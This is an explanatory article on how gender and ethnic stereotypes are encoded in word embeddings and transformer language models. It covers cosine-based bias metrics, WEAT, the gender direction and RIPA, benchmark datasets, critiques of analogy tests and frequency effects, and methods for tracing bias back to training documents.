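# Where stereotypes sit inside language models: word embeddings, attention and attempts at removal

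## Word vectors, attention and what counts as a stereotype

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing that contain social stereotypes. For example, nurses in these texts are mostly "she" and engineers mostly "he". The trained models reproduce these associations, which must be encoded somehow in the numbers that make up each model. Since about 2016, researchers have tried to find where the associations are encoded and how to remove them.

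The practical concern is harm, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) divide into two kinds in their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. A system causes allocational harm when it distributes jobs or credit unfairly, for example by ranking documents with women's names lower in a search for programmers. It causes representational harm when it demeans or ignores a social group.

### Word vectors and cosine similarity

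A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word. The idea goes back to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. The simplest way to build a vector is therefore to count the words that appear near a word. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin use, "cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times, near "data" 8 times and near "computer" twice, so its vector is (442, 8, 2). The vector for "digital" is (5, 1683, 1670), and for "information" (5, 3982, 3325).

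The usual way to compare two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The dot product v · w multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the products. The length |v| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Without dividing by length, frequent words would look similar to almost everything because their counts are larger. "Information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

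The same arithmetic can measure a gender association. In an invented example, he = (3, 1), she = (1, 3) and nurse = (2, 4). The dot product of "nurse" and "she" is 2×1 + 4×3 = 14 and their lengths are √20 and √10, so the cosine is 0.99. For "nurse" and "he", the dot product is 10 and the cosine is 0.71. The gap of 0.28 is a crude measure of how much closer "nurse" is to "she" than to "he".

Practical systems learn their vectors instead of counting. Word2vec, which a team at Google released in 2013, trains a small classifier to tell a word's real neighbours from randomly drawn words, then keeps the classifier's weights as the word vectors. GloVe, from Stanford University in 2014, fits its vectors to how often words occur together across a whole collection of text. The vectors typically contain 50 to 1,000 numbers, none of which has a clear meaning on its own. Both methods produce static word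 embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector, so "club" has the same vector whether the sentence is about golf or a sandwich.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have replaced static embeddings in most uses. But every transformer still begins with a table of similar vectors, one for each token (a common word or a fragment of a rarer one). Findings about stereotypes in word2vec are therefore relevant to the first step of a modern model, though not necessarily to the later ones.

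### One sentence through a transformer

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one variant, the decoder-only transformer, as the standard architecture of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, although OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its recent models. Much of the research on stereotypes has used GPT-2, a smaller decoder-only transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. Its smallest version has 12 layers, also called blocks, and represents each token by 768 numbers.

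Suppose the input is "The nurse said that". The model first looks up each of the four tokens in its embedding matrix, a table with one row per token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Newer models usually encode position inside the attention step instead. Either way, the row for "nurse" is the same in every text the model processes.

From here on the model keeps a running vector at each of the four positions, which researchers call the residual stream. Each block adds to it twice:

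x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The model also rescales the vector before each of these steps, though most analyses leave this out of their formulas. The additions are important because they make the vector at any layer the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier components, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Attention is the step that combines words. An attention head multiplies the running vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query q, a key k and a value v. To update position i, the head compares that position's query with the key of every position j up to and including i, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

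score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

αᵢⱼ = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

output of the headᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key, and m runs over the same positions as j. Softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. If the last token, "that", had scores of 0, 2, 1 and 0 for "The", "nurse", "said" and itself, the weights would be about 0.08, 0.61, 0.22 and 0.08. The head's output would then be mostly the value vector from "nurse". A fourth matrix converts this output to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the running vector at "that". Each block runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve heads per block.

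An attention head uses queries and keys to weight each token, but its value and output matrices determine what information it passes on. A head can therefore give "nurse" a large weight without passing on anything about gender.

The feed-forward part of the block follows attention and processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, each with two weight vectors. To compute a neuron's activation, the model takes the dot product of the running vector with the first weight vector and applies a simple nonlinear function, which in the plainest version turns negative values into zero. The model then multiplies the second weight vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Many newer models add a further multiplication, called a gate. A neuron could, for example, have a first vector that matches caring professions and a second that raises the score of "she", but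 experiments are needed to determine whether trained models contain such neurons.

By now the vector at "nurse" has changed from the row in the table into a contextual representation, which depends on the sentence and differs from layer to layer. In a decoder-only model, it depends only on "nurse" and the words before it, so "The" can affect it but "said that" and a later "he" cannot. BERT, a 2018 Google model that appears in many early bias studies, instead fills gaps in a text, and its attention covers the words on both sides.

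To predict the next word, the model takes the final vector at the last position, "that", and computes its dot product with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. Many models reuse the embedding matrix for these output vectors. The resulting scores, called logits, are converted into probabilities by another softmax. Because the prediction is made at "that", the word "nurse", two positions earlier, can influence it only through attention heads. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the general rule that components communicate only through the residual stream and that feed-forward layers act only within their own position.

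Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, tested this sentence on GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the probability of "she" was 22.4% and that of "he" 3.1%, with the remaining three quarters spread over other words. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", "he" rose to 31.5% and "she" fell to 2.4%. They measure bias by dividing the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by that of the pronoun that fits it. This ratio was about 0.14 for "nurse" and 13.1 for "man".

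These figures also show why the search for a location makes sense at all. Softmax divides every word's score by the same total, so the total cancels when one probability is divided by another:

ln(p(she) / p(he)) = logit(she) − logit(he) = h · (u(she) − u(he))

In this formula, h is the final vector at "that", after rescaling, and u(she) and u(he) are the output vectors of the two pronouns. For "nurse" the left side is ln(22.4 / 3.1), or about 1.98; for "man" it is about −2.57. Because h is a sum of contributions, a researcher can calculate how much of the 1.98 each head and neuron supplied. But later components compute their outputs from what earlier ones added, so switching off one head can change the contributions of many others.

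### Stereotypical and factual gender

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) distinguishes factual gender from stereotypical gender. Factual gender is part of a word's meaning, as with "mother", "woman" or "king". Stereotypical gender is an association that the meaning does not contain, and it can differ between cultures and periods. In the paper's examples, a model that continues "The sister is nice, isn't" with "she" is applying a rule of English, but the same continuation of "The nurse is nice, isn't" rests on a generalisation about nurses. Adjectives can carry stereotypical gender as well as occupations, and one of the paper's test prompts asks for the gender of "the nurturing person".

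Names are hard to classify as either factual or stereotypical. "Mary" does not mean "woman" in the way that "sister" does, and a person's gender may not be the one their name suggests. Veloso and Schütze follow earlier work in counting names as factual, and acknowledge that this can be inaccurate.

Researchers also differ on what an unbiased model would do. For Vig and colleagues, it would give "he" and "she" equal probability after an occupation, a ratio of 1. This standard is simple but assumes two genders, which they partly address with experiments on the singular "they". Other researchers compare the model with a stated baseline, such as its training text or employment statistics, and call it amplification when the model's association is stronger. A model that faithfully reproduces a lopsided training text could pass the second test but fail the first.

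### Readable, used and removable

Studies often conclude that a stereotype "sits" in a certain layer, head or neuron. That can mean that the stereotype can be detected there, that the model uses it there, or that removing it there changes the model's behaviour, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

To show that information can be read from a model's internal vectors, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes the vectors as input and predicts a property such as the stereotypical gender of an occupation. If the probe succeeds on words it was not trained on, the vectors contain the information in some form. But as Vig and colleagues note, the vectors may contain it by coincidence, without the model using it, and it can be hard to separate what the probe learned from what the model had already learned.

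Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention. Vig and colleagues explain their method with a medical analogy. A drug may affect a patient directly, but it may also cause headaches for which the patient takes aspirin, and the aspirin has effects of its own. In the model, a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin. They run GPT-2 on "The nurse said that" but set one neuron to the value it would have had after "The man said that". The resulting change in the probability of "he" relative to "she" is the indirect effect through that neuron. To measure the direct effect, they change the word to "man" but hold the neuron at its "nurse" value. Zhang and colleagues use the term "patching" for replacing a component's output with its output on another input. Ablation instead sets the output to zero or to an average.

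A claim of removal is stronger still. It means that an ablation or a lasting edit to the model weakens the stereotyped predictions across many sentences, while the model otherwise works as before.

The three do not always occur together. Suppose a head in block 5 adds 3 units in the direction that favours "she" over "he", and a neuron in block 8 subtracts 3 units. A probe at block 6 will find the gender association easily, but the two contributions cancel before the output. Zhang and colleagues cite such cancellation as a reason not to treat a large activation as proof that a component matters. Or suppose that two heads can both carry the association from "nurse" to "that", and the second contributes more when the first is off. The model does use the first head, but ablating it changes little. An ablation can also succeed for a bad reason, if it brings "he" and "she" closer together not only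 after "nurse" but also after "sister", which is female by definition.

### The test sets

A single sentence about a nurse is not enough to test whether a model's behaviour has changed. Researchers in this area repeatedly use five collections of test material, and critics have found flaws in several of them.

- WinoBias, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2018, consists of sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and the system has to decide which person the pronoun refers to. Half the correct answers fit gender stereotypes about the occupations and half go against them, so the difference in accuracy measures the bias.
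- StereoSet (Nadeem and colleagues, 2020) covers gender, profession, race and religion. In its sentence-level part, each item offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated way to complete a sentence.
- CrowS-Pairs (Nangia and colleagues, 2020) contains pairs of sentences that differ in only a few words, usually the ones that name a social group. The score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the more stereotyping sentence more probable, across nine types of bias that include race, age and disability.
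- BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (Parrish and colleagues, 2022), asks multiple-choice questions about short scenes with two people from different social groups. In one version the scene leaves the answer open and "unknown" is correct; in the other, added details settle it.
- Bias in Bios (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) is a collection of nearly 400,000 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. A classifier predicts the occupation from the text, and researchers compare how often it is right for women and for men in the same job.

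## Measuring stereotypes in static word vectors

Comparing "nurse" with "he" and "she" alone makes the result depend on the quirks of those two words. Researchers avoid this by averaging cosines over longer word lists or by combining several word pairs into one gender direction, a line in vector space along which every word has a position. Both methods date from 2016.

### The gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a public set of word2vec vectors built from Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. They scaled every vector to length 1 and kept 26,377 common words and phrases.

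Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" should cancel what the two words share and leave mostly gender. In practice, the differences for other pairs, such as "woman" minus "man", are not parallel to this one, partly because words have other uses ("man the station", "to grandfather a regulation") and partly because word counts from any finite text are noisy. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male.

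They then computed the principal components of the ten difference vectors. The first principal component is the direction that accounts for the largest share of the variation in a set of vectors. Here it accounted for most of the variation, far more than it does for ten random vectors. They used it as the gender direction g, a vector of length 1.

A word's position along g is its projection, the dot product w · g. Because both vectors have length 1, this equals their cosine. In the earlier invented example, with he = (3, 1), she = (1, 3) and nurse = (2, 4), the direction from "he" to "she" is (−2, 2), which becomes (−0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. Scaled the same way, "nurse" is (0.45, 0.89), so its projection is about 0.32 on the "she" side. A word at (2, 2) would have a projection of 0.

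To put a single number on a whole embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues average over a set N of words that ought to be neutral:

DirectBias_c = (1/|N|) Σ_{w in N} |cos(w, g)|^c

The exponent c sets how strictly the score measures bias. At c = 1, each word contributes the absolute value of its cosine with g, while at c = 0, any overlap with g counts as 1. For 327 occupation words and c = 1, the average was 0.08. The paper took this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component, but the figure is hard to judge without a baseline. A random direction in 300 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.05 with any given vector.

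The order of the occupations is better evidence. Homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian and socialite were closest to "she", while maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher and captain were closest to "he". Ten American crowd workers rated how stereotyped each occupation was, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the projections. GloVe vectors built from web pages put the occupations in a similar order (rank correlation 0.81).

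Bolukbasi and colleagues also searched for word pairs x and y that differ in the way "she" and "he" do:

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The distance limit keeps out pairs of unrelated words. Ten crowd workers judged each of 150 of the resulting pairs. Of these, 72 were judged appropriate by at least five workers, such as queen–king, and 29 were judged stereotyped by at least five, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon.

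Gender can also affect how close two gender-neutral words are. "Receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football". When Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from the vectors for "receptionist" and "softball" and rescaled them, their similarity fell by 67%. They call this indirect bias, and the direct-bias formula does not detect it.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

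Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled their method on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words into paired categories. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction times with cosines. It needs two lists of target words, X and Y, for example male-typed and female-typed occupations, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, for example male and female words. Each target word w gets an association score:

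s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size then compares the two target lists:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose two male-typed occupations score 0.12 and 0.08, and two female-typed occupations score −0.10 and −0.06. The list means are 0.10 and −0.08, so they differ by 0.18. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is 0.106, and the effect size is 0.18 / 0.106, or about 1.7. If all four scores were ten times smaller, the difference would shrink to 0.018, but the effect size would still be 1.7. The effect size, which cannot exceed 2, therefore measures how far apart the two lists are relative to the spread of the scores, and it can be large even when every association is tiny.

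A permutation test checks whether a random division of the same words would separate as well. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), which covers European languages, explains that a large effect size alone could be an accident of how the vectors lie in space. Four words allow six divisions into two pairs, with differences of means of 0.18, 0.04, 0, 0, −0.04 and −0.18, and the real division has the largest. Caliskan and colleagues define the p-value as the share of divisions that score strictly higher, which here is 0. If the real division is also counted, as is common in permutation tests, the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17, the smallest possible with four words. Eight words in each list allow 12,870 divisions, enough for very small p-values.

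Caliskan and colleagues used word lists from psychology to apply the test to GloVe vectors built from 840 billion tokens of web text. The last column gives the effect sizes from the earlier experiments on people.

| Association | Effect size in the vectors | p-value | Effect size in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.81 | below 0.001 | 0.72 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with arts | 1.06 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
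| Male words with science, female words with arts | 1.24 | 0.01 | 1.47 |

Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of effect sizes directly, because the "subjects" of WEAT are words and those of the psychological test are people. The 1.81 means that the male and female names hardly overlap in their association with career words, not that the vectors are more sexist than the public. Caliskan and colleagues again found large and significant effects when they repeated their tests on the Google News vectors.

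They also compared a gender score for each of 50 occupation words with the percentage of women in that occupation, from 2015 US labour statistics, and found a correlation of 0.90. For 50 first names used by both men and women, the correlation with the share of women among people with that name in the 1990 census was 0.84. Some of what WEAT detects therefore accurately reflects who does which job, though it still counts as stereotypical gender under Veloso and Schütze's definition.

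### A century of American text

If word vectors follow employment, they should change as employment changes. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) averaged the vectors of words for women and, separately, those of words for men, then compared each occupation's distance from the two averages. In the Google News vectors, this measure had a correlation of about 0.71 with the share of women in an occupation (r² = 0.499). Caliskan and colleagues found a stronger correlation of 0.90, but they used different occupations, vectors and formulas.

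To study historical change, Garg and colleagues used separate embeddings for each decade from 1910 to 1990. The link between occupations' gender associations and employment was significant in every decade, though sometimes much weaker, with r² as low as 0.123. On average, occupations became less associated with men from the 1950s to the 1990s as more women entered them. But in every decade, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the words for men.

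The gender associations of adjectives also changed, most sharply from the 1960s to the 1970s when neighbouring decades are compared, at the height of the women's movement. Words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", slowly became more associated with women after 1960, at a rate that would have made them neutral shortly after 2020. Words for physical appearance showed no significant change. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but had dropped out of the top hundred by 1990. The method also picked up ethnic stereotypes. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "monstrous" in 1910 and "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990.

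Garg and colleagues then tested whether the Google News vectors contain stereotypes that employment figures don't explain. They used the share of women in each occupation to predict both its vector score and its stereotype rating by crowd workers. The two sets of prediction errors had a correlation of 0.81. So when crowd workers rated an occupation as more female or more male than its share of women predicted, its vector score tended to differ from the prediction in the same direction.

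*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* extends the comparison across languages, using WEAT scores from 82 Wikipedia collections and 75 collections of web text.

### Analogies that exclude an answer

The best-known evidence of stereotypes in word vectors is also among the weakest. To complete "man is to doctor as woman is to x", the standard solver looks for the word with the highest value of

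cos(x, woman) − cos(x, man) + cos(x, doctor)

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual analogy software never returns any of the three input words. Given "he is to doctor as she is to", it therefore cannot return "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer. When they removed this restriction and ran the solver on the Google News vectors, the result changed from "nurse" to "doctor". For "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", it changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer".

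The unrestricted answers do not show that the vectors are free of stereotypes either. For x = doctor, the last term of the formula is 1, its highest possible value. If the cosine of "nurse" and "doctor" were 0.6, the solver would choose "nurse" over "doctor" only if the cosine of "nurse" with "woman" minus its cosine with "man" exceeded the same difference for "doctor" by more than 0.4. This advantage for input words also causes errors on harmless analogies. On a standard test set, accuracy fell from 74% to 21% once Nissim and colleagues allowed input words as answers, mostly because the solver gave answers such as "man is to king as woman is to king".

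The pair search of Bolukbasi and colleagues has a similar limitation, because a pair of identical words always scores 0. Its results also depend on settings with no obviously correct value. With the original vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent words, the answer for "man is to doctor as woman is to" was "doctors" at a distance limit of 0.8, "nurse" at 0.9, "midwife" at the original 1.0 and "woman" at 1.2. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, it was "gynecologist" at all four limits. The original vocabulary narrowly excluded that word, which ranks 51,839th by frequency.

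Selective reporting makes analogies even less reliable as evidence of bias. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which researchers meant to ask "black is to criminal as caucasian is to x" but accidentally swapped the two groups. The researchers still found an answer that seemed to show the expected bias by looking further down the list. One answer reported in a later version of the study ranked 7,172nd on average when Nissim and colleagues repeated the query with the standard solver. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases, but they object to using analogies to test for them.

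### The choice of words

The gender direction and WEAT avoid the problem of the excluded answer, but both depend on which words the researcher chooses. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected the word lists of earlier studies and examined them on three collections of English text. They found that social biases and linguistic features of the lists can affect the measurements, and that researchers often reuse lists outside the context they were made for. A replication, *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), reproduced most of their results.

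The ten pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues include "female" and "male", but in the Google News vectors both words lie on the female side of the gender direction. The researchers suggest that this may come from phrases such as "male nurse", in which the writer mentions a man's gender because it is unexpected. Crowd workers also supplied 100 words that they considered stereotypically male or female. Checking whether each word was closer to "daughter" or "son" classified 91% of them correctly, compared with 75% for "female" and "male".

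Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed how easily a researcher could exploit WEAT's dependence on the choice of attribute words. WEAT rated "door" as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both tests gave an effect size with the maximum magnitude of 2 and a p-value of 0.

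They regard these reversals as highly significant, but the p-values mean little. Two target words can be divided in only two ways, so under the definition of Caliskan and colleagues the p-value must be 0 or 0.5 (unless the scores are tied). The effect size is equally uninformative here, since the formula always gives 2 or −2 for one word against another when it uses the population standard deviation. The example is a strong argument against very short lists, but it is less relevant to the tests of Caliskan and colleagues, which mostly used eight words per list.

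Fixed lists can also miss a stereotype. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) notes that an American expert might not think to test for caste, and so might miss associations with certain Indian surnames. The paper proposes an algorithm that automatically finds groups of names and the words associated with them. In a crowdsourcing study, the associations it found largely agreed with human stereotypes.

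### Word frequency and vector length

A more basic problem is that the scores depend on how common a word is. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, scored every word in a large vocabulary by subtracting its average cosine with eight male words from its average cosine with eight female words. The most frequent words tended to score as male in both word2vec and GloVe vectors, and rare words tended to score as female in GloVe.

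Common words might really occur in more male contexts, so Valentini and colleagues ran a control in which they randomly shuffled the words of the April 2021 English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion tokens. Every word kept its frequency but lost its context, so no stereotype could remain. They made five shuffled versions, trained new vectors on each and averaged the scores. Frequent words still scored as male, with large effects from about 10,000 occurrences upwards. Only about one in twenty of the words they tested are that frequent, but these are the words researchers are most likely to study.

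Valentini and colleagues suggest that the scores pick up the unequal frequency of the gendered words themselves. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in their Wikipedia text and "she" 3.5 million times. As an alternative, they tested a measure that uses only counts of nearby words:

log( P(x | female words) / P(x | male words) )

Here P(x | female words) is the probability of finding x near one of the female words. This measure leaned slightly towards male at all frequencies but did not depend clearly on frequency. But it misses indirect evidence, such as two words that rarely occur together but appear in similar contexts.

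How much word frequency distorts a bias score depends on the comparison. WEAT subtracts the average score of one target list from that of the other, so a shift that affects both lists equally cancels out. The shift remains when the words in one list are more common than those in the other, or when a researcher uses a single word's score to label it male or female. Frequency could also explain part of the constant lean towards men that Garg and colleagues found for evenly mixed occupations, though Valentini and colleagues did not test those historical vectors.

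Ethayarajh and colleagues had earlier given a mathematical reason to expect such effects. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths, and a vector's length depends on its word's frequency. Suppose a target word w has length 1 and a dot product of 2 with both x and y, and so is equally associated with them. If x has length 4 and y has length 5, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, and the WEAT score is 0.1 instead of zero. They prove that, for word2vec and GloVe under idealised assumptions, a neutral word scores zero only if x and y are equally frequent in the training text.

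Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude from this and the behaviour of the effect size that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) accepts the conclusion and advises caution with WEAT results. The argument holds for neutral words, since any score other than zero is too large. But for a word with a real association, the same distortion could make the score smaller. Ethayarajh and colleagues also thought the problem often goes unnoticed for gender because male and female words come in pairs of roughly equal frequency. The Wikipedia counts are roughly equal for "boy" and "girl", but "man" is almost twice as frequent as "woman" and "he" more than three times as frequent as "she".

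As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association, or RIPA, which is the dot product of the word's unscaled vector with a gender direction of length 1. Under the same idealised assumptions, a neutral word scores zero however often "he" and "she" occur, because RIPA does not divide by the lengths of the word vectors. They expect the choice of word pair to matter little as long as all pairs have roughly the same difference vector, which was only approximately true of the ten pairs used by Bolukbasi and colleagues. RIPA has no significance test, and they argue that vectors alone cannot support one, because the reliability of an association depends on how often the words occur together in the training text.

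Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to show that word vectors reproduce known human associations. Others later used it to predict whether a system built on the vectors would treat people unequally. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) tested that use and found no reliable relationship between WEAT scores and unequal treatment by such systems. An embedding with a lower WEAT score is therefore not necessarily a safer choice for a system that ranks job applicants.

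## How training text puts stereotypes into word vectors

Word2vec starts with random vectors, so any stereotype in the finished vectors must come from training. The program learns only which words occur near each other, but this is enough for it to associate "nurse" with women, even though nobody labels the word as a female occupation.

### From neighbouring words to mutual information

Skip-gram with negative sampling, the version of word2vec that most bias studies use, keeps two vectors for each word. The word vector w is the one researchers later study, and the context vector c represents the same word when it appears near another word.

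Suppose the training text contains "she works as a nurse". The program treats "nurse" and "she" as a real pair because they occur close together. It also makes k false pairs by combining "nurse" with randomly drawn words. It then adjusts the vectors slightly, so that the dot product w · c rises for the real pair and falls for the false ones. If "nurse" often occurs near "she", their dot product rises until the upward and downward adjustments balance.

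A short calculation gives the balance point. The program treats 1 / (1 + exp(−w · c)) as the probability that a pair is real. Its predictions are best when this equals the actual share of real pairs among all training pairs of the two words, which means that

w · c = log(number of real pairs / number of false pairs)

With N real pairs in the whole text, the two words form N × p(w, c) of them. If the random draws follow word frequency, they also form about k × N × p(w) × p(c) false pairs. Therefore

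w · c = log[ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ] − log k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. If "nurse" makes up one in 10,000 words overall but one in 2,500 of the words near "she", the PMI is log 4, or 1.39.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that this version of word2vec implicitly factorises a table of PMI values, shifted by a constant. It approximates this table, which has a row and a column for every word, by multiplying two much smaller ones that contain the word vectors and the context vectors. GloVe does something similar with the logarithms of co-occurrence counts.

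### The score along "he" minus "she"

PMI can also be written as log[p(w | c) / p(w)], where p(w | c) is the probability of finding w near c. Subtracting the value for "she" from the value for "he" removes both p(w) and the constant log k:

w · c(he) − w · c(she) = PMI(w, he) − PMI(w, she) = log[ p(w | he) / p(w | she) ]

This formula contains the context vectors of "he" and "she", but researchers measure gender with word vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore assume that each context vector is the matching word vector multiplied by a constant λ, and that the factorisation is exact. The result is

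w · (he − she) = (1/λ) log[ p(w | he) / p(w | she) ]

Dividing by the length of he − she gives their RIPA score for this pair of words.

Suppose a word occurs 300 times in 1,000,000 "he" contexts and 100 times in 500,000 "she" contexts. The two probabilities are 0.0003 and 0.0002, so their ratio is 1.5 and its natural logarithm is 0.41. The ratio is smaller than the threefold difference in raw counts because there were half as many "she" contexts.

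In the Wikipedia text that Valentini and colleagues used, "he" is 3.36 times as frequent as "she", so a word that occurred three times as often near "he" as near "she" would still score slightly female, at about −0.11. Valentini and colleagues regard the rarity of female words as a separate bias, which can be found by simple counting. The score along "he" minus "she" is meant to ignore it.

### Where the vectors differ from the text

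In practice the factorisation cannot be exact, because a table for 50,000 words has 2.5 billion cells, while two sets of 300-number vectors contain only 30 million numbers. If it were exact, each word's score would follow directly from the text. This gives a way to test the claim that a model only reflects its training text.

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and compared each word's actual gender score with the score an exact fit would give. Scores are averaged over ten word pairs such as "woman" and "man", and a negative score indicates a female association.

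| Word or group | Score expected from the text | Score in the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| queen | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| king | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| 68 stereotyped words, average size | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words with factual gender, average size | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 200 other frequent words, average size | 0.125 | 0.119 |

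The vectors amplified the gender associations of stereotyped words and of words with factual gender, but on average left those of other words unchanged. Some words did not follow the average. "Doctor" leaned female in the text but was almost neutral in the vectors, and "architect" went from slightly female in the text to male in the vectors.

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to second-order similarity. Two words can get similar vectors because they share many neighbours, even if they rarely occur together, as with "Toronto" and "Melbourne". "Nurse" may likewise move towards "woman" because both occur near the same other words, which adds to the effect of their direct co-occurrence. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison in the table does not test it.

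The size of the effect is also uncertain. The stereotyped words came from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues found by searching another set of word2vec vectors. Such a search favours words with strongly gendered vectors, so it could exaggerate the average amplification. The expected scores also depend on two constants that Ethayarajh and colleagues had to estimate. But wrong values would rescale all words' expected scores in much the same way, so they would not easily explain why only some groups changed.

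Vectors can even acquire associations that are absent from the text. Valentini and colleagues found that frequent words scored as male in vectors trained on shuffled Wikipedia. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) describes a more general effect in vectors trained on shuffled text, where the average cosine between random words depends on how frequent they are. Such scores reflect the training method and the choice of cosine, not a stereotype in the text.

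Training text also does not match the makeup of the workforce. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) examined Dolma, the three-trillion-token training collection of an open language model called OLMo. Only 28 of 220 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones, and women were scarcer in the text than in US employment statistics. These are raw counts, so they reflect both stereotypes about occupations and the general rarity of female words. The first OLMo model, a transformer, generated text with a slightly larger imbalance than its training data.

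### Tracing a score to individual documents

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) asked how much each training document contributes to a WEAT score. They defined a document's contribution as the score of the original vectors minus the score after deleting the document and retraining. Retraining for every document would take far too long, so they estimated the result for GloVe.

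The method first subtracts the document's word pairs from the co-occurrence counts. It then estimates the new vector of each word in the WEAT lists with a single correction:

new vector ≈ old vector − (1/V) H⁻¹ (gradient without the document − gradient with it)

The gradient describes how the training error changes as a word's vector moves, and the matrix H describes how the gradient itself changes. Holding GloVe's context vectors and other parameters fixed makes the method feasible, because each word then needs only its own small matrix instead of one enormous matrix for all V words in the vocabulary. Finally, the method recalculates WEAT from the new vectors.

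Brunet and colleagues tested the estimates on Simple English Wikipedia and on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. In the newspaper vectors, the association of science with male words and arts with female words had an effect size of 1.14. Because GloVe's training is partly random, the effect size varied between runs on the same text, with a standard deviation of 0.124. This variation would hide the effect of a single article, so the researchers deleted groups of documents, retrained several times and compared the average change with their estimate. The two agreed closely (r² of at least 0.985 in every setting), although the method underestimated the change when a deletion reversed the association.

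Deleting a random group of documents changed a score significantly in only 2 of 36 cases, compared with 38 of 40 for groups that the method had selected. Removing 0.07% of the newspaper articles reversed the association. The selected articles also affected word2vec, although the method was not designed for it. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most, under 1% of the collection, reduced word2vec's effect size from 1.35 to 0.11, and word2vec solved analogies about as well as before.

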